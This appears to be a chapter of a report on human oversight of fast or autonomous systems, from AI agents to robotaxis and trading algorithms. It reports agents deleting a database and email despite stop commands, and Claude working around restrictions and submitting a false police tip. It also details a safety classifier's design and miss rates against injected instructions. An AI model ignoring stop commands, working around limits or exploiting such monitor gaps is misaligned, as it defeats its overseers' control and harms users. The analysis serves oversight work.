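| Kind of failure | All 695 incidents | 453 with low autonomy | 242 with high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 (22%) | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Someone could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it | 60 (9%) | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
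| Someone tried to stop the AI or hand over to a person, and failed | 42 (6%) | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could undo the harm or put it right | 42 (6%) | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

The second row includes the 60 incidents in which people regained control only after a consequential action had begun or finished. Of these, 54 (90%) involved high autonomy, which is 22% of all 242 high-autonomy incidents. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a company's working database and all its backups in about nine seconds. A supervisor who needed ten seconds to read and understand the command would have been too late to stop the deletion.

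The third row covers systems that carried on after someone objected. In 25 of these 42 incidents, the system had low autonomy. For example, the companion chatbot Replika continued making sexual advances after users rejected them. In the other 17, the system acted more independently. In one, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her email. It continued despite the repeated stop commands she sent from her phone, and had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and shut it down.

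Like crash investigations, these records cannot show how often failures happen, because journalists rarely report cases where a person stops an agent in time. Most high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so differences between the columns may reflect newer products or changes in what journalists report. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that their search missed about 230 in total. The incidents are most useful as proof that certain failures happen, including some that an attentive person could not have prevented.

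### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

Late in the evening of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out.

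According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the testing process. It told the police on 7 October. The police had not noticed the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. They called the delay "unacceptable".

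The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the instructions from Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but they did not ban submitting forms in general. A priori control has this weakness because the people who write the rules have to foresee the failure. Submitting the false tip would not have produced a software error, because the form worked as intended.

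According to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), most of the other incidents in Anthropic's report involved what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. This makes supervision harder because the agent appears to be making normal progress, and the supervisor doesn't get the alert that a stop would have provided.

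### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect and deal with anomalies
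- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices.

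Most coding agents are not high-risk systems, so the evidence from them is indirect. It suggests that people are fairly good at meeting the requirement to disregard or override output when they understand what they are reviewing and the agent has not yet acted. They reject many plans and often correct finished work.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found five in which users could not easily intervene between sending a request and receiving the result. Providers can fix this by adding a stop control that works from wherever the supervisor is. But a stop button would not have saved a database that an agent deleted in nine seconds. For actions that fast and damaging, the agent would have to wait for approval or be unable to perform them at all.

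Detecting anomalies is the hardest requirement to meet. The scientists found the fly error only by retracing the agent's steps, and Anthropic took ten weeks to find a false police tip in its own test. Knowing about automation bias does not seem to be enough either. One developer admitted to trusting the agent about unfamiliar software libraries but lacked the knowledge to check it.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and Anthropic argues that regulators should not demand it, because constant approvals would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but the approval records and its experiment with testers support the argument. Passi and Singh stress instead that the employer must give supervisors enough time, training and authority. Otherwise, the named overseer may become what Elish calls a moral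 crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

An organisation could test whether its overseers are effective. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording how long reviewers take to approve an action, how often they edit or reject one, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also suggests showing them proposed actions that contain a serious error, with the actions blocked so that a wrong approval does no harm. This would measure the share of bad actions that people catch, which is missing from the usage records. For agents that work alone and hand over when they meet a problem, the paper suggests timing how long the person takes to acknowledge the request and how long they take to regain competent control. Both times are needed because drivers in the driving experiments had their hands on the wheel within seconds but took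 much longer to steer steadily.

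## Models and operating records of supervising many systems or very fast ones

A driver supervises one car, but a company that runs driverless taxis, drones or AI agents saves labour only if each person can supervise several. The number a person can supervise depends on how often each system needs help and how long the help takes. A person may be unable to supervise even one system if it acts faster than they can follow.

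### The fan-out model

The usual estimate comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define a robot's *neglect time* as how long it can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can run:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

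If an AI agent works for 30 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the fan-out is 30/2 + 1 = 16. The person helps each agent in turn, and the first needs help again when they finish with the sixteenth. A car driven by hand has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is one.

Designers can raise fan-out by making a system run longer unattended or by reducing the time a person needs to help it, but these goals can conflict. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that must be instructed in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the person gains nothing. A slower robot also has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it gets less done.

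Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of systems. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Someone with a single robot doesn't have to choose and has little to recall. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they stopped making progress. This overestimated neglect time in practice, since users stepped in earlier because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get past an obstacle.

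### When several systems need help at once

The figure of 16 assumes that the agents never need help at the same time. If they need it at random times, some will have to wait. The table shows the results of a standard queueing model for the same agents. It assumes that working times average 30 minutes, helping times average two minutes, and both vary widely, following exponential distributions.

| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help begins |
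|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48% | 1.3 minutes |
| 12 | 69% | 2.8 minutes |
| 16 | 86% | 5.4 minutes |
| 24 | 99% | 16.4 minutes |

A person supervising 16 agents has nothing to do 14% of the time, yet an agent that needs help waits more than five minutes on average. If a shared fault stops all 16 at once, the last one waits half an hour.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy for more than 70% of the time. On that basis, the limit in this example would be about 12 agents. They also corrected the fan-out formula by adding waiting time:

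fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits an average of three minutes for help, the result falls from 16 to 30/(2 + 3) + 1 = 7. This wait includes time in the queue and time before anyone notices that the agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction.

They tested it on 12 people, most with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated attack drones. The drones flew themselves, and the person changed their routes and schedules when something unexpected happened. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four planning displays people used. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

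The 36% reduction came with the most automated display, which let drones arm and fire by themselves unless the person objected within 30 seconds. People struggled with a display that predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes, because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough. But the experiment suggests that silent failures can limit a supervisor more than the queue of requests does, and hiring more staff to answer requests would not fix silent failures.

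### Remote staff for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ remote staff for situations the software cannot resolve, such as an unusual road closure. Most of these staff can only advise. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told the US senator Edward Markey in a letter that its staff cannot steer or brake, and that if a lorry receives no answer, it should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

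Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, uses a similar system. According to Waymo's letter, its remote staff do not watch the cars. A car sends a request, keeps driving itself, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. Answers take "a matter of seconds" on average. Remote staff therefore avoid a long, uneventful watch, but none of them are looking for errors the car has not reported.

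Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars as a last resort. They can take control only when a car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the car limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

As of 17 February, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide had 40 cars per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, but only three per operator in Saudi Arabia. It reports 20 cars per operator for Pony AI, another Chinese company. Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of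 February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026).

The fan-out formula implies that one person can serve 43 cars only if each car drives itself for at least 42 minutes for every minute of help. The real requirement may be lower, since some of Waymo's 3,000 cars will be charging or under repair. With 70 people on duty at all times, Waymo's staff work about 11,800 hours a week. Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week, so its staff could spend an average of at most 106 seconds on each. The cars therefore do most of the driving themselves, but a ride could still include several short requests for help.

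Nobody outside the companies can calculate the actual fan-out. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often staff help their vehicles. Most did provide some information about communication delay:

| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 |
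| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to person, 80 back |
| Zoox | At worst 333 |

Markey's office criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, partly because of the longer delay. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 metres per second travels 9 metres in that time, but at Tesla's limit of 10 mph it travels only 1.3 metres. When staff only advise the car, an extra tenth of a second matters little compared with the seconds they need to look at the scene and answer. It is more dangerous if the scene changes while they are deciding, so the car has to check that their advice is still safe.

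All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. A car that requests help because it cannot interpret a scene may also be unable to detect an incorrect answer. It is better able to reject advice that would cause a collision, because its own sensors can detect that danger.

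Remote support can also fail when many cars need it at once. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, requests from Waymo's cars overwhelmed its remote staff, and groups of cars stood motionless at junctions. This is the case where a shared fault stops all 16 agents, and the average number of requests on a normal day is a poor guide to it. According to its letter, Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and can bring in more people or take robotaxis out of service. That works if demand builds gradually, but cars already on the road in a blackout will still need help.

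Some robotaxis also carry a person who watches the road. Tesla told Californian regulators that its service in the state relies on human drivers in the cars as well as remote staff. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* reports that Tesla has reduced the number of in-car monitors, though some of its cars still have one or travel with a chase vehicle. An in-car monitor can notice a silent failure, which is not the job of Waymo's remote staff. But each car needs its own monitor, who has the same dull task as Uber's safety operator in the Tempe crash.

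### Monitoring hazards around different vehicles

The fan-out formula also assumes that all the systems are alike. Wang and colleagues' October 2026 hazard-monitoring study suggests that differences between systems matter. The same people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a drone, using cameras, a vibrating vest or both. Hazards could approach the car from eight positions on the ground, and the drone from 14 positions at three heights.

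| Average self-rating | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness with cameras only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Situation awareness with the vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Situation awareness with both | 25.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload with cameras only | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Workload with both | 4.8 | 5.8 |

People felt less aware of the situation and felt a higher workload when they monitored the drone than when they monitored the car. A company that moved staff from cars to drones might therefore have to give each person fewer vehicles. It could not estimate how many fewer from this experiment, because participants monitored one vehicle at a time and had no time limit for reporting what they had noticed. The vest's vibrations were also harder to interpret for the drone, since they had to convey height as well as direction, so the vest's design may explain part of the difference.

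### Market events too fast for people

Financial markets have the longest record of machines acting faster than their supervisors. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered much of the loss within half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the events in a joint report later that year.

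At 2:32 pm, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began trading the contracts with one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

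At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. The pause interrupted the cycle, though it was hardly long enough for a person to find out what was happening. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices, whereas a car crash cannot be reversed. The cause is still disputed. The exchange's operator rejected the emphasis on one selling program, and US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with contributing to the market crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

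Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had more time to intervene but used it badly. It had put new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth, where the change reactivated an old, unused function. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, on 1 August 2012 Knight's system sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million.

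Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Staff later had time to step in, but they did not understand the problem. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers as well.

Many price movements end before anyone could step in. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes, in which a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, about 14 per trading day. They noted for comparison that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that they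 are in trouble.

Johnson and colleagues suggested that the fastest events came from groups of competing algorithms, with no human involvement. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attributed such events mainly to market rules and to a type of order that takes every available price on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. On this account, a single large order could cause a spike without competition between algorithms. Brogaard and colleagues (2018) found that high-frequency traders usually traded against extreme price movements in single shares, which would dampen them, but not when several shares moved at once.

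The critics' reading weakens the claim that machines had created a new kind of market, but a person watching the screen still could not have stopped a half-second spike, whatever started it. The count also does not show that 18,520 interventions were necessary, since many brief price changes may have done little harm.

### Agents that act faster than people can read

An AI agent can act faster than its supervisor can check, even if it is much slower than a trading algorithm. If an agent runs a command every three seconds and a person needs ten seconds to read one carefully, the agent runs 1,200 commands in an hour and the person can read only 360 of them.

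If the person reads the agent's commands in order, they also fall further behind. After an hour, they are reading a command that ran 42 minutes earlier. They can keep up by always skipping to the latest command, but then a harmful command has a 70% chance of going unread. If the agent waits for approval of each command, the person can read everything, but the agent works at less than a third of its full speed.

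Running agents in parallel reduces the share of commands one person can check, to one in ten with three agents at this speed and about one in 33 with ten. Reading every command from ten agents would take 34 people working without breaks. The fan-out formula gives a more favourable answer only if the agents can safely run unattended between requests for help, which the supervisor cannot check.

Agents that use the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time, so errors can arrive together, as requests did in the San Francisco blackout. Reading a fixed share of commands does not limit the damage. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and prepared deletions that would have disrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

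### Automatic guards

When people are too slow, an automatic safeguard usually acts first. People set its limits in advance and handle the cases it cannot resolve.

| Guard | What it does | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Brakes when a collision is close | Driving, and hazards the sensors miss |
| Trading halt | Stops trading after a large, sudden price change | Setting the limits and reassessing prices during the halt |
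| Spending cap | Refuses payments above a fixed total | Choosing the total and approving exceptions |
| Action-screening classifier | Blocks an agent's action if it appears harmful | Writing the rules and reviewing repeated blocks |

American exchanges extended trading halts after the flash crash. If a share's price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The pause interrupts automated trading and gives people time to think.

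A spending cap is simpler because it doesn't require judging whether an action is sensible. An agent with a $500 cap cannot spend $5,000, however fast it works. But 20 agents with separate $500 caps could spend $10,000 between them, and a cap does not prevent harm that involves no spending, such as deleting files. The cap must also be able to block the action. The Knight account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders, and the firm built up positions worth billions.

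A classifier has a harder task because it must judge what an action means. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Actions that only read information, and edits inside the user's project, run without being checked by the classifier. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is a separate language model. It identifies the action's actual effect, compares it with more than 20 rules, and determines whether the user authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not clearly authorise the agent to delete copies of the code on a shared server.

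This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve a bad action. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, in case they contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans those files and pages and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes a final decision. Anthropic measured both versions:

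| Test | Quick decision only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked, among 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, among 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second look greatly reduces false alarms but increases misses. If an agent acts every three seconds, the quick decision alone would wrongly block about 100 actions an hour, and the full process about five. Even at the lower rate, an agent doing harmless work could reach the limit of 20 blocks in about four hours, and Claude Code would then return to manual approval.

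The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of these figures but also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases include only actions that an employee refused or somebody identified afterwards, so they leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

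Later tests gave somewhat lower miss rates. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the comparison with human testers. In tests on artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

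An agent with a guard can do well in a test even if the guard contributes little. The company Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read. With an automated check on, none of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models. But only 0.09% succeeded without the check, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all the attacks. The guard's effect was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which automated review reduced the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. The researchers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test is a poor way to rank the companies.

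### Supervising the guard

The main objection to automatic guards is that somebody has to supervise them too. A classifier gives no sign when it wrongly allows an action. People who trust the guard may also check less or let agents do riskier work. A person cannot check each of the guard's decisions in real time, and Bainbridge made the same argument about control rooms.

Safeguards can also do harm by acting when they should not. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, mostly funds. Each halt followed the rules, but together they made it harder for traders to value the funds and correct their prices.

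The best reply to the objection is that people can supervise a guard at their own pace. They can spend a day studying its past decisions and changing its rules, instead of judging each command within three seconds. Their corrections come too late to stop the harmful actions they find, but may prevent later ones.

Reading a random sample of a classifier's decisions is a slow way to find its mistakes. If one in 10,000 of the actions it allows is harmful, a person who reads 1,000 of them at ten seconds each will spend almost three hours and have only about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one. Testing the classifier with known harmful actions, which are blocked from running, reveals far more in the same time, but only about the kinds of harm that the testers think to include.

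The guard also needs someone to take over when it reaches its limits. After repeated blocks, a person who may have ignored the agent for hours has to find out what the agent was trying to do and whether the guard was right to block it. In Claude Code's unattended mode, nobody is there to ask, so the program ends the session.
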